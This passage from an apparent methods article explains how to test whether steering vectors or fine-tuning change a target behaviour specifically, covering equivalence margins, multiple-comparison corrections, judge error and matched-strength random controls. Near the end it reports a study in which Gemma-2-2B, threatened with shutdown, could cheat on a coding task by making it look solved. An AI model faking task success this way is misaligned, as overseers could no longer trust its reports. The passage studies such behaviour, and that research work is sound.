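Kwon (2026) used this check in *They Infer What You Meant*, a study of communicative intent, meaning what a person wants from a message. In the experiments, people shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. Three of the six models often gave feedback to people who only wanted recognition. Steering raised the share of replies that respected this wish from 65 to 98 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B, from 60 to 95 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57 to 85 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

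An obvious alternative explanation is that the vector suppresses feedback regardless of what the person wants. To test this, Kwon sorted the models' ordinary replies by whether they offered feedback, ignoring what the person had wanted, and fitted a direction that separates the two groups. Its cosine with the steering vector was only 0.09 to 0.13 in the three models, which Kwon treats as decisive evidence that the vector doesn't simply suppress feedback.

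But a behavioural pair in the same study favours the rival explanation. When people explicitly asked for criticism, the vector cut the share of replies that gave it from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 per cent in the other, and from 68 to 42 per cent in Llama. Kwon suggests that at this strength, the steered intent overrides what the person asked for. Kwon may be right about the mechanism, but the two Qwen models still withheld criticism from nearly everyone, as the rival explanation predicts.

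A low cosine is weaker evidence than a behavioural pair for several reasons.

- **The fitted direction may not control the behaviour.** It separates replies with feedback from replies without it, but adding it to the activations may not be the most effective way to change feedback. A vector can be nearly at right angles to it and still affect feedback through later layers.
- **Small overlaps can have large effects.** In the matched-strength part of their study, Luo and colleagues found that random directions almost at right angles to their vector still had 26.5 per cent of its effect on average.
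- **Noise lowers the cosine.** If an estimated direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one and the rest is random error, its expected cosine with any other vector is half what it should be. The direction for feedback came from a limited number of unevenly divided replies.

A cosine also means little without a comparison. Random directions in the communicative-intent study had cosines of 0.01 to 0.09, so 0.13 is low but slightly above chance. Lee measured a high cosine, 0.785, between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, then withdrew the result because shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

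Comparing directions still helps the evaluator decide which rivals to test, especially when paired items are hard to write. If a rival's cosine is well above the values for shuffled labels, the evaluator should test that rival first.

### Designing pairs that can fail

Each half of a pair needs room to change, like any behaviour on a panel. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that steering can change agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims separately. In Qwen3-30B, a vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point.

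However, the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim in the main test and almost no false ones. A vector that increased all agreement would therefore have appeared to affect only false claims, because agreement with true claims could not rise. The opposite test, which reduced agreement with true claims, had the same problem because agreement with false claims could hardly fall. A harder set of questions gives better evidence because 49.8 per cent of the unsteered answers agreed with misinformation, which left room for the rate to rise or fall. On these questions, the vector for genuine agreement still changed its own target 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour.

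Small sets of items also make it hard to show that the second half of a pair stayed the same. As in Raj's capability tests, a harmless intervention can fail the test even when equal numbers of answers change in each direction. With 64 items in which the user is correct, five changes each way put the lower 99 per cent bound at about −0.115, below the limit of −0.10. With four times as many facts and the same proportion of changes, the bound would be about −0.057, which is within the limit.

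The opposite problem occurs when none of the answers change. The bound for Qwen's written answers to correct users is exactly zero because nothing changed on any of the 64 facts, so every resample of them also shows no change. Steering could still harm such answers. Even if it harmed 6.9 per cent of them in general, there would be a 1 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 64 independent facts.

Each pair can distinguish the intended change only from changes that would produce different answers to its two versions. If a model disagrees with a user who is correct, it may be opposing the user or just saying "no" more often. The evaluator could test this by adding a correct user who asks, "A whale isn't a fish, is it?" A contrarian model would insist that it is a fish, while a model biased towards "no" would agree with the user. The evaluator has to think of that possibility before writing the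 item, and a model with some other habit that nobody has considered could still pass every pair. Reading a sample of the answers, or running an open search for differences, can suggest which pair to write next.

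## Estimating each change and showing that there was none

To call an intervention null, an evaluator has to show that the target and every behaviour on the panel changed by too little to matter. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it measures how surprising the data would be if the true change were zero. A small study rarely produces surprising data, whatever the intervention did, so a non-significant result can mean either that nothing changed or that the study had too few items to detect a change.

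Developers who compress language models face the same problem, because they want to show that the smaller version behaves like the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims of this kind. None came with an equivalence margin set in advance or item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so readers could not check them.

### The smallest detectable effect

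Suppose an evaluator asks the same n questions before and after an intervention and marks each answer right or wrong. If a share d of the results change in either direction, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(d/n). The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one sample of questions to another. The smallest detectable effect is the true change that the study has a good chance, usually 80 per cent, of finding significant at the 5 per cent level:

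smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 √(d/n)

If 10 per cent of the results change, this comes to about 8.9 percentage points with 100 questions, 2.8 with 1,000 and 0.9 with 10,000.

The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the questions. Singh found that compression typically changed 14 per cent of the results on MMLU but only 4.8 per cent on GPQA, a harder test. Showing equivalence within the same margin therefore takes nearly three times as many questions on MMLU as on GPQA. Comparing the two runs question by question also reduces the number needed. Across 1,707 comparisons in public data, treating the runs as separate samples would typically have required 4.2 times as many questions.

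When no formula fits the test, an evaluator can plant an effect of known size and check whether the test detects it. Luo and colleagues recommend doing this before drawing any negative conclusion. They built artificial vectors partly aligned with the direction that raises their anti-sycophancy score fastest. Their screening test detected vectors with a cosine of 0.20 to this direction but missed those at 0.15. The real steering vector had a cosine of 0.154, so failing that test would have been weak evidence against it.

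### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the change is large enough to matter, and requires evidence to reject it. The usual method is the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure. For an equivalence margin of m, one test checks whether the data rule out a true change of −m or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out +m or higher. If the data rule out both, the evaluator can conclude that the change lies within the margin.

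When each test uses the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −m and +m, because a 90 per cent interval leaves out 5 per cent on each side.

The table gives invented results for a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, with a margin of ±3 points. In every row, steering changes 10 per cent of the answers.

| Questions | Stopped agreeing | Started agreeing | Change (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within ±3 points? |
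|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | −5.2 to +5.2 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 52 | 48 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 560 | 440 | −1.2 | −1.7 to −0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 80 | 20 | −6.0 | −7.6 to −4.4 | Yes | No |

With 100 questions, the estimated change is exactly zero, but a drop of five points remains possible. The 1,000-question study gives much better evidence that nothing important happened, although its estimate is −0.4 points. With 10,000 questions, the drop is real but too small to matter.

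Real studies also find differences that are significant but within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of ±10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

In a large enough study, almost any effect becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports the smallest margin that its data would support. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90 per cent interval, which is 2.0 points for the −0.4 result in the table. Readers can compare it with whatever margin they consider reasonable.

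Planning an equivalence test requires a different calculation from planning a test for a difference. Singh gives the number of questions as

n = d ((z₁ + z₂) / m)²

where z₁ is 1.645 for tests at the 5 per cent level and z₂ depends on the desired chance of success. One of the comparisons was between two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems, and their results differed on 17.66 per cent of them. For a margin of ±2 points and an 80 per cent chance of success, Singh sets z₂ at 0.84 and arrives at 2,730 problems.

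That number is too low because, when the true difference is zero, the estimate can miss on either side, and a z₂ of 0.84 allows for only one side. With 2,730 problems, the chance of success is about 60 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent requires a z₂ of 1.28, which means about 3,780 problems, and more if the true difference isn't zero.

### Training that worked without moving the target

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* applies an equivalence test to fine-tuning. The target behaviour is grounding, which means following the evidence in the prompt even when it conflicts with the model's memory. The researchers found 1,089 facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete correctly from memory. They then put a false version of each fact in the prompt and asked for the completion again. Their score, the update rate, is the number of answers that follow the prompt divided by the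 number that follow either the prompt or memory.

In one arm they trained the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that earn a higher reward than the others. The reward was F1, which here measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The training questions came with ordinary supporting passages, so the reward didn't directly encourage the model to trust a prompt over its memory.

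Across four training runs with different random seeds, the update rate rose by an average of 0.006, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.012. An equivalence test with a margin of ±0.044 gave p = 0.0001. The 90 per cent interval, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.002 to 0.010. A small rise is therefore likely, but it is less than a quarter of the margin. The paper describes this as a bound on the effect and doesn't claim that the effect is zero.

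The training clearly had an effect, because F1 rose from 0.442 to 0.563. If the target is grounding, then judging by these scores the training changed the wrong behaviour. The test could also have detected a larger effect on grounding, as two positive controls show. Fine-tuning on examples in which the prompt contradicts memory raised the update rate by an average of 0.063, and training on preferences between pairs of answers raised it by 0.092.

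The pattern held on Qwen2.5-3B, where GRPO changed the update rate by −0.002 (−0.008 to 0.004) and raised F1 from 0.566 to 0.670. A single run on Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results.

### Where the margin comes from

The margin of 0.044 is the gain from fine-tuning on conflicting examples rather than ordinary ones. The result therefore has a concrete meaning, which is that GRPO improved grounding by less than a known method did on the same test. But the margin came from the study, so nobody could have fixed it beforehand. It is also an estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.034 to 0.055.

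The main GRPO arm would pass at any of these values, but the result for a second arm, in which the model was prompted to emphasise the evidence, depends on which value is used. That arm gained 0.017 on average, and its 90 per cent interval extends to about 0.035, so it passes at 0.044 but narrowly fails at 0.034.

A gain can be smaller than another method's and still matter. A true gain of 0.03 would lie within the margin, although it is two-thirds of an improvement that the paper treats as moderate. Half of the known gain, 0.022, would be a safer margin. The main GRPO arm would still pass, but the arm with the evidence prompt would not.

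Other studies justify their margins by comparing them with larger, known differences. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters.

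An equivalence test can be meaningless if its margin ignores the size of the effects. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models that call software tools towards or away from carrying out harmful requests, such as rejecting job applicants from poor areas. They compared steering vectors built from the model's own behaviour with vectors built from the behaviour of a compressed copy. All five comparisons passed an equivalence test with a margin of ±7 points, which a reviewer had suggested after the results were known. But in Ministral-3-8B, the vectors changed the rate of harmful calls by only 5.6 to 6.9 points, so a vector that did nothing would have differed from a working one by less than the margin. Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the margin late and call the analysis exploratory.

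Trying several margins shows how much the result depends on the choice of margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five ways of routing text through a model. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03 and 0.05. The study also included a different kind of router, which lowered the loss by 0.033 (90 per cent interval 0.025 to 0.041). This confirmed that the test could detect a difference, but at a margin of 0.05 even this router would have counted as equivalent.

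Sometimes a slightly smaller margin would reverse the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a difference with a 90 per cent interval of 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale. This passes the equivalence test at the chosen margin of 0.25 but would have failed at 0.20.

### Related items and repeated runs

The standard-error formula above assumes that the questions are independent. Questions written from the same template often succeed or fail together, so 20 of them contain less information than 20 unrelated questions. If N answers come in groups of k, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

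N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For example, 800 answers in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 119.

The *PRISM* test has 800 answers per condition, but they come from 40 scenarios, each run in five languages with four seeds. The scenarios fall into 19 families of related requests, so Bonás and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole families. One vector raised the rate of harmful calls in Llama-3.1-8B by 19.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.5 to 34.5. Treating the 788 usable pairs of answers as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of at most seven points either side.

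Results also vary between training runs. In the context-grounding study, the first run with the evidence prompt raised the update rate by 0.036 (p = 0.007). Over four seeds, the average gain fell to 0.017 and its 95 per cent interval included zero. The first p-value was valid, but it accounted only for the choice of facts, not for the randomness of training. The intervals over seeds have the opposite limitation, because all four runs used the same 1,089 facts. The main GRPO arm changed grounding by −0.002 on a separate multiple-choice test, which gives some reassurance about that arm.

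Random choices can even reverse a ranking. Some compression methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights. Singh compared two such methods in eight combinations of model and test, drawing five different samples for each. In five of the eight, the choice of sample changed which method performed better.

Repeated runs are useful only if something relevant varies between them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested equivalence on the averages of three runs at temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's answers. The runs differed only through small effects of the hardware and server, so their close agreement didn't show how the result would change with new questions. The paper notes that a paired test on its 5,000 problems would have been stronger, but the researchers couldn't run one because they had not linked each problem's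 results across conditions.

### Testing many behaviours at once

If an evaluator tests 67 unchanged behaviours at the 5 per cent level, about three will appear to have changed (67 × 0.05 = 3.35). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 97 per cent.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent or less. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. The context-grounding study applied this to the first runs of five GRPO variants. The smallest p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.035 and remained significant, but the next rose from 0.027 to 0.108 and was no longer significant.

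The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes at 5 per cent. The evaluator again sorts the p-values and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as changes. In a panel of 67, Holm's method reports nothing unless the smallest p-value is below about 0.00075. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the twentieth smallest p-value only has to be below about 0.015 for the first 20 results to count as changes, though roughly one of them may be false.

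Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for side effects, when the evaluator will test the findings again on new prompts. Holm's method is better when a single false alarm would have serious consequences, such as blocking the release of a useful intervention.

Both corrections also make real changes harder to detect, so finding no significant side effects after correction is even weaker evidence of specificity than finding none without it.

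A null verdict requires every behaviour to pass its own equivalence test. If the only claim is that all the behaviours stayed within their margins, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single failure blocks the claim. But some tests are likely to fail by chance. If each of 67 independent tests has a 99 per cent chance of passing, all of them will pass only about half the time. At 80 per cent each, they will almost never all pass. Luo and colleagues, whose main test also required every part to pass, therefore report each part separately and warn that a failure is only as informative as the weakest part. A large panel needs either many items per behaviour or a more modest claim that names the behaviours still in doubt.

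### Opposite changes that cancel

An equivalence test on an average doesn't show whether individual items changed. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Across all the comparisons, the share of results that changed was typically about five times the change in accuracy.

On the six behaviours that Braun found hardest to steer, steering moved about half of the items the wrong way, so an average change near zero on those behaviours doesn't mean that the vector did nothing.

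The remedy is to report how many items changed in each direction, for both the intervention and a control. In the context-grounding study, steering at one strength made 11.7 per cent of the answers start following the prompt and 1.5 per cent stop. With random vectors, 1.5 per cent started and 2.9 per cent stopped. If the average stays flat but far more items change than under the control, it is too early to conclude that the intervention did nothing.

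### When the intervention changes the denominator

The update rate leaves out undecided answers, which don't clearly follow either the prompt or memory. An intervention can change the number of undecided answers, as in this invented example with 100 facts.

| | Follows prompt | Follows memory | Undecided | Update rate | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
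| **After** | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The update rate stays at 50 per cent even though the model follows the prompt on 20 fewer facts. Even a very precise equivalence test on this rate would lead to the wrong conclusion that the intervention did nothing.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports this fault in its own results. When a model was steered against grounding in one experiment, the update rate gave an estimated effect of −0.040. Counting every fact changed the estimate to −0.162, four times as large. In another model, the same kind of steering left 41 per cent of the answers undecided, compared with 27 per cent for a random vector.

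The list of facts can also shift if the evaluator checks what the model remembers while steering is on, because the vector then affects which facts enter the test. The evaluator can correct both faults by choosing the list once with the unsteered model, dividing by its full length, and reporting the undecided answers separately.

The paper does this only for steered models. Its results for trained models, including the 0.006 for GRPO, use a fixed list of facts but still divide by the number of decided answers. A change in the number of undecided answers could therefore have hidden part of an effect.

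Missing scores cause a similar problem when a judge refuses to rate an answer or replies in the wrong format. Bonás and colleagues leave such answers unlabelled and calculate how far they could change the result. For example, one vector reduced harmful calls in Llama-3.1-8B from 547 of 787 rated answers to 338 of 790. Each condition had 800 answers in total, so the reduction would be between 24.9 and 27.8 percentage points whatever the missing labels were.

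### Checking the judge

Even with a fixed set of answers, the scoring rule can change the measured result more than the intervention does. When Singh changed only the rule that finds the final answer in a model's text, one model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

A judge that makes random errors also shrinks real effects. Suppose it recognises a share h of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If both shares are the same before and after the intervention, then

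measured change = (h − f) × true change

With h at 0.7 and f at 0.2, a true change of 10 points appears as a change of 5 points in the judge's scores. An equivalence margin of ±5 points on those scores would allow a true change of up to 10 points in either direction, so a poor judge makes it easier to conclude wrongly that nothing happened.

Evaluators can estimate these errors by comparing the judge's ratings with people's on a sample of answers, but simple agreement can mislead. People rated 83 per cent of the written answers that Luo and colleagues collected as factually correct, so a judge that rated every answer correct would have agreed with them 83 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which calculates a score for each label (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and gives rare and common labels equal weight. The same judge would score only about 0.23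 on factual correctness.

Their real judge scored 0.562 across all the labels, below the required 0.80, and zero for at least one important label, so they treated its 246,528 labels as exploratory.

Without human ratings, a second judge can at least show that the scores are uncertain. Bonás and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 rate the same 952 possible harmful calls by Llama-3.1-70B, and the two ratings differed on 59 per cent of them. By Claude's ratings, steering cut harmful answers from 429 to 120 out of 800, a fall of 38.6 percentage points. By Grok's, it cut them from 146 to 47, a fall of 12.4 points. Both sets of ratings showed that steering reduced harm by a similar proportion (72 and 68 per cent), but they differed so much on how often the model behaved harmfully that a margin in percentage points would mean something quite different under each judge.

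The formula for a judge's errors no longer applies if the intervention changes how often the judge is wrong. The context-grounding study scored answers by searching for the expected words, and these scores agreed with a model judge less often on steered answers than on answers from trained models. Steered models often mention an answer without committing to it. One of the researchers labelled 100 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, without seeing either score. The labels matched the model judge more often than the word search.

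The only evidence for the GRPO result is the word search. That search detected the gains from the other kinds of training, so it can detect changes in grounding, but errors in it may have made the 0.006 somewhat too small.

### Saying what a small sample can't resolve

*Emotion steering moves cheat* is unusually clear about the limits of its data. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models, so the findings need particular caution. The author told Gemma-2-2B that it had failed seven attempts at a coding task and would be shut down if the eighth failed. The model could cheat by making the task look solved. The author then took a direction in the model's activations that predicted cheating and subtracted it, to see whether the model would cheat less.

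With 30 to 50 answers per condition, the 95 per cent interval for a difference was about ±20 to 25 points. The post therefore says its results can't exclude a 20-point effect in any single situation. It also warns against using the interval for a single rate, about ±14 to 18 points, because both rates being compared are uncertain.

The post tested three situations and had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, score the answers. Five of the six changes were within 10 points of zero, and the sixth, scored by Opus, was −30. The post concludes that the data rule out a large, consistent reduction in cheating. Sonnet's scores support this, with an average change of zero. The average change in Opus's scores was −9 points, and the interval around it extends to a drop of about 20, so the verdict on those scores should be "undetermined". The two judges scored the same answers, so their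 partial agreement doesn't make the sample larger.

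## Comparing with control interventions of equal strength

An intervention can change the target score for reasons that have little to do with its intended content. A strong enough push on a model's activations in almost any direction changes its answers, and some of those changes will look like the intended one. A control intervention tests for this by disturbing the model just as strongly without the intended content. For a steering vector, the control is usually another direction added at the same layer, while for fine-tuning it requires a separate training run.

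Suppose a vector cuts agreement with mistaken users from 60 to 45 per cent. If random vectors of the same strength leave agreement at about 60 per cent, the vector's direction matters. If they cut it to 47 per cent, the disturbance alone could explain nearly all of the drop.

### Kinds of control

The most common control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed vector is typically about 1/√d. For Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, this is about 0.014, so random vectors are almost at right angles to the steering vector.

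Random directions often have little effect, but this depends on the model and the behaviour. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane, and planes made from two random directions had minimal or no effect in five of six models. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which switches a model's output between languages, random directions of equal length made some larger Qwen models drift substantially from Chinese towards English. The evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of random directions instead of assuming it is zero.

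A second option is to draw random directions from the subspace spanned by the few directions along which the model's activations vary most. These controls resemble the model's normal activity more closely, so later layers may respond to them more.

Sign-flipped controls, also called label-shuffled directions, are even closer to the real vector. To make one, the evaluator swaps the desired and undesired labels in about half of the example pairs, chosen at random, and averages the differences again. The control keeps the same examples, layer and method but loses the consistent labelling.

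Finally, the evaluator can scale any of these directions to match the vector's effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence on neutral prompts, instead of matching the vector's length.

### Why equal length is not equal strength

Luo and colleagues match directions on the quantity

κ = average of KL(p₀‖p_c) over neutral prompts

Here p₀ is the set of next-token probabilities without steering, and p_c is the set after adding cv, where v is a direction of length one and c is the strength. The neutral prompts are unrelated to the target behaviour, and the average covers 16 tokens per prompt.

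For a small push, κ depends on the direction as well as the length. Let a(x) be the rate at which the log-probability of token x changes as c grows from zero. The probabilities must keep adding up to one, so the average of a(x), weighted by p₀(x), is zero. The KL divergence therefore has no term proportional to c, and its leading term is ½c² times the weighted average of a(x)². In vector notation, averaged over the neutral prompts, this is

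κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, a square table of numbers that describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to pushes in each direction. vᵀ is v written as a row, so vᵀFv is a single number that measures the model's sensitivity to pushes along v.

Suppose this sensitivity is 0.32 for a steering vector and 0.02 for a random direction. At equal length, the steering vector changes the output 16 times as much, as measured by κ. Reaching a κ of 0.10 takes a strength of 0.79 with the steering vector and 3.16 with the random direction. A control of equal length would therefore be far too weak, and would make the steering vector look more special than it is.

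The same approximation shows what matching on κ leaves free to vary. If s is the behaviour score and ∇s is the direction in activation space that raises it fastest, then

Δs ≈ c vᵀ∇s = √(2κ) × vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, a direction has a large effect on the score only if it is well aligned with the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs the output in general. A test of specificity should compare directions on this relative alignment.

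Both formulas hold only for small pushes. Luo and colleagues planted directions with a known alignment to ∇s at a κ of about 0.10. When they increased the alignment tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, the effect rose only 2.5 times, from 1.70 to 4.27. The formula predicts a roughly tenfold rise if the sensitivities are similar. Matching on κ therefore allows a fair comparison at one strength, but it doesn't predict the effects at another strength. The match also depends on the choice of neutral prompts.

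### 960 matched directions in Qwen3-14B

Luo and colleagues used this method to audit their vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 320 random directions, 320 from the subspace of the eight main directions of variation, and 320 sign-flipped directions. For each direction, they searched for the strength that gave a κ between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the neutral prompts for this search, so they couldn't tune any strength to the sycophancy score.

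The steering vector raised the score by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. Random directions raised it by an average of 1.12, or 26.5 per cent as much. The table compares the vector with the strongest controls.

| Controls (320 of each) | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
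| **Main subspace** | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| **Sign-flipped** | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The unadjusted p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of controls and k is the number that match or beat the vector. Luo and colleagues adjusted the p-values for the three comparisons using Holm's correction and required each to be below 0.01. The vector met this threshold against the random and subspace controls but narrowly missed it against the sign-flipped ones.

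The number of controls limits how small the p-value in such a test can be. In an earlier run with 100 directions of each kind, the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 0.030, which was too high for any vector to pass, however large its effect.

The audit also included a stricter test of the questions on which the vector did worst. It compared the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, which was −1.50 for the steering vector, with the corresponding value for the controls. The vector failed this test against all three kinds of control, so it failed the audit, which required a vector to pass every part.

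#### Why sign-flipped directions resemble the vector

Random flips should cancel out whatever the example pairs have in common, but they never do so exactly. The small remainder still lies partly along the original vector, either forwards or backwards, and scaling it up to full strength restores much of the original push. The typical size of the cosine between a sign-flipped direction and the original vector is about

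A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the original vector scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is therefore the typical share of a pair's difference that lies along the vector. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem. In this audit, A was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. The spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of examples and layers in two related Qwen series.

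A quarter of the sign-flipped directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original vector. The four that outperformed it were close copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

Clean data can make this control harder to beat. In the extreme case, every pair has exactly the same difference, so every sign-flipped direction is either the original vector or its reverse. About half of the controls then tie with the vector, so it can never pass, even though its labels are perfectly consistent.

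The p-value is still valid despite this. The test assumes that if the labels carried no information, swapping them within any pair would give equally likely data. The real vector would then be no more likely than the sign-flipped ones to rank near the top, however similar they all are. But the group here included near-copies of the real vector, so the vector's failure to stand out is much weaker evidence against it than a failure to stand out from unrelated directions would be.

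Beating random directions shows that direction matters, but it doesn't show that the chosen vector is the only one that would work, or even that it is much better than many others. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had 73 per cent of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85 per cent. They carried out this analysis after seeing the results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

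### Positive controls and failed tests

A negative result would mean little if no vector could pass such a demanding test, so Luo and colleagues also ran it on vectors for two other behaviours: continuing English text in French and detoxifying text. They used 999 controls of each kind and 512 questions.

| Model | French | Detoxifying |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | Passed | Failed |
| **DeepSeek-V2-Lite** | Passed | Passed |

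The test can therefore be passed, including the part about the worst-affected questions. But none of the three passes held up when the researchers allowed for a slight departure from the assumption behind sign-flipping.

Luo and colleagues warn that a failed test is not evidence of no effect. Their sycophancy vector failed the test, but reversing the vector changed the sign of its effect, so it clearly affected the score. The failure means only that the study did not establish everything the test required. The planted directions checked only the test of averages, so nobody knows how large an effect must be for the test of the worst questions to detect it.

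The choice of control also changes how sensitive the test of averages is. Planted directions about as well aligned with ∇s as the sycophancy vector (0.15) failed when they had to beat the 95th percentile of all three kinds of control. An alignment somewhere between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough to pass against random directions alone, even under the stricter rule that no control could beat the planted direction. Readers therefore can't interpret a failed control test without knowing which controls were used and what threshold the vector had to beat.

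### Why random directions did nothing in another study

Raj ran similar comparisons on seven behaviours in four models, at 109 settings chosen to keep capability losses within fixed limits. Each setting had 20 controls of each kind. The gain is the change in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, counted as positive when the probability moves in the intended direction.

| Direction | Average gain | Settings where the vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
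|---|---|---|
| **Steering vector** | 0.124 | – |
| **Random, equal length** | 0.001 | 96% |
| **Sign-flipped** | 0.001 | 72% |
| **Random, matched on KL** | 0.003 | 84% |

Random directions had about 1 per cent of the vectors' effect here, compared with 26.5 per cent in the sycophancy audit. Matching on KL doesn't explain the gap, because Raj's KL-matched controls also had almost no effect. But the matching succeeded for 94.7 per cent of attempted controls overall and only 82 per cent in Mistral.

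The way each study counted gains probably explains much of the difference. Raj steered each behaviour up and down, and counted a fall as a gain when the aim was to reduce the behaviour. Suppose any disturbance raises a model's sycophancy score by 0.05. A random direction then has a gain of +0.05 when the aim is to raise the score and −0.05 when the aim is to lower it, which average to zero. Raj's average would hide this shift, whereas Luo and colleagues measured only increases.

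Their results point to a drift, meaning that disturbing this model tended to raise the score whatever the direction. The average effect of random directions was 1.12. If reversing a direction always reversed its effect, the average would have been about zero, because a random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite.

The steering vector's effects in its two directions, +4.23 and −3.90, average only 0.17, so almost all of its effect changed sign when the vector did. We therefore can't conclude that disturbance accounts for 26.5 per cent of the effect, or simply subtract the drift among random directions from the vector's score.

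Steering strength may also matter. Drift that doesn't depend on the sign of the steering should grow roughly with the square of the strength, while an effect that reverses with the sign grows in proportion to the strength. Halving the strength would then halve the intended effect but cut the drift to about a quarter. Raj's limits on capability loss may have kept the steering weak enough for drift to be small, but the two studies don't report strength on a common scale.

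The studies also used different scores. Luo and colleagues measured a difference in log-probabilities, which has no upper limit, while Raj's probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and barely change when a model is already almost certain. Averaging over seven behaviours could also cancel drifts in opposite directions.

For sign-flipped controls, the two studies agree more than their averages suggest. These directions point along the original vector about as often as against it, so their average effect should be close to zero even if some have large effects. The steering vector's effect did not exceed the 97.5th percentile of its sign-flipped controls in 28 per cent of Raj's settings, and in 47 per cent of those for Llama-3.1-8B. With 20 controls, that percentile lies between the two strongest, so Raj treats these shares as descriptive. They still show why a report should give the spread of the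 controls' effects as well as the average.

Drift also appears in longer texts. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had OLMo-3.1-32B write long stories and steered it towards social events, such as a new alliance or a broken friendship. Their control was one random vector of the same length, at right angles to the steering vector. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of social events changed, compared with 100 unsteered stories.

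| Strength | Vector | Reversed vector | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| **32** | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The 95 per cent intervals for the random direction are −11.2 to −1.9 and −12.9 to −2.7, so it probably did reduce social events. The vector was better at removing social events than at adding them when compared with no steering, but when compared with the random direction it was better at adding them (+23.7 points at strength 16) than at removing them (−17.8 points).

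Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, so it isn't clear which comparison is fairer. Any disturbance might reduce social events, or this direction might happen to do so. Averaging the results for the vector and its reverse gives −3.6 points at strength 16 and −3.3 at strength 32, which suggests a general drop about half as large as the random direction's effect. Testing several random directions and the reverse of each would distinguish between these explanations.

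### Controls for more specific rivals

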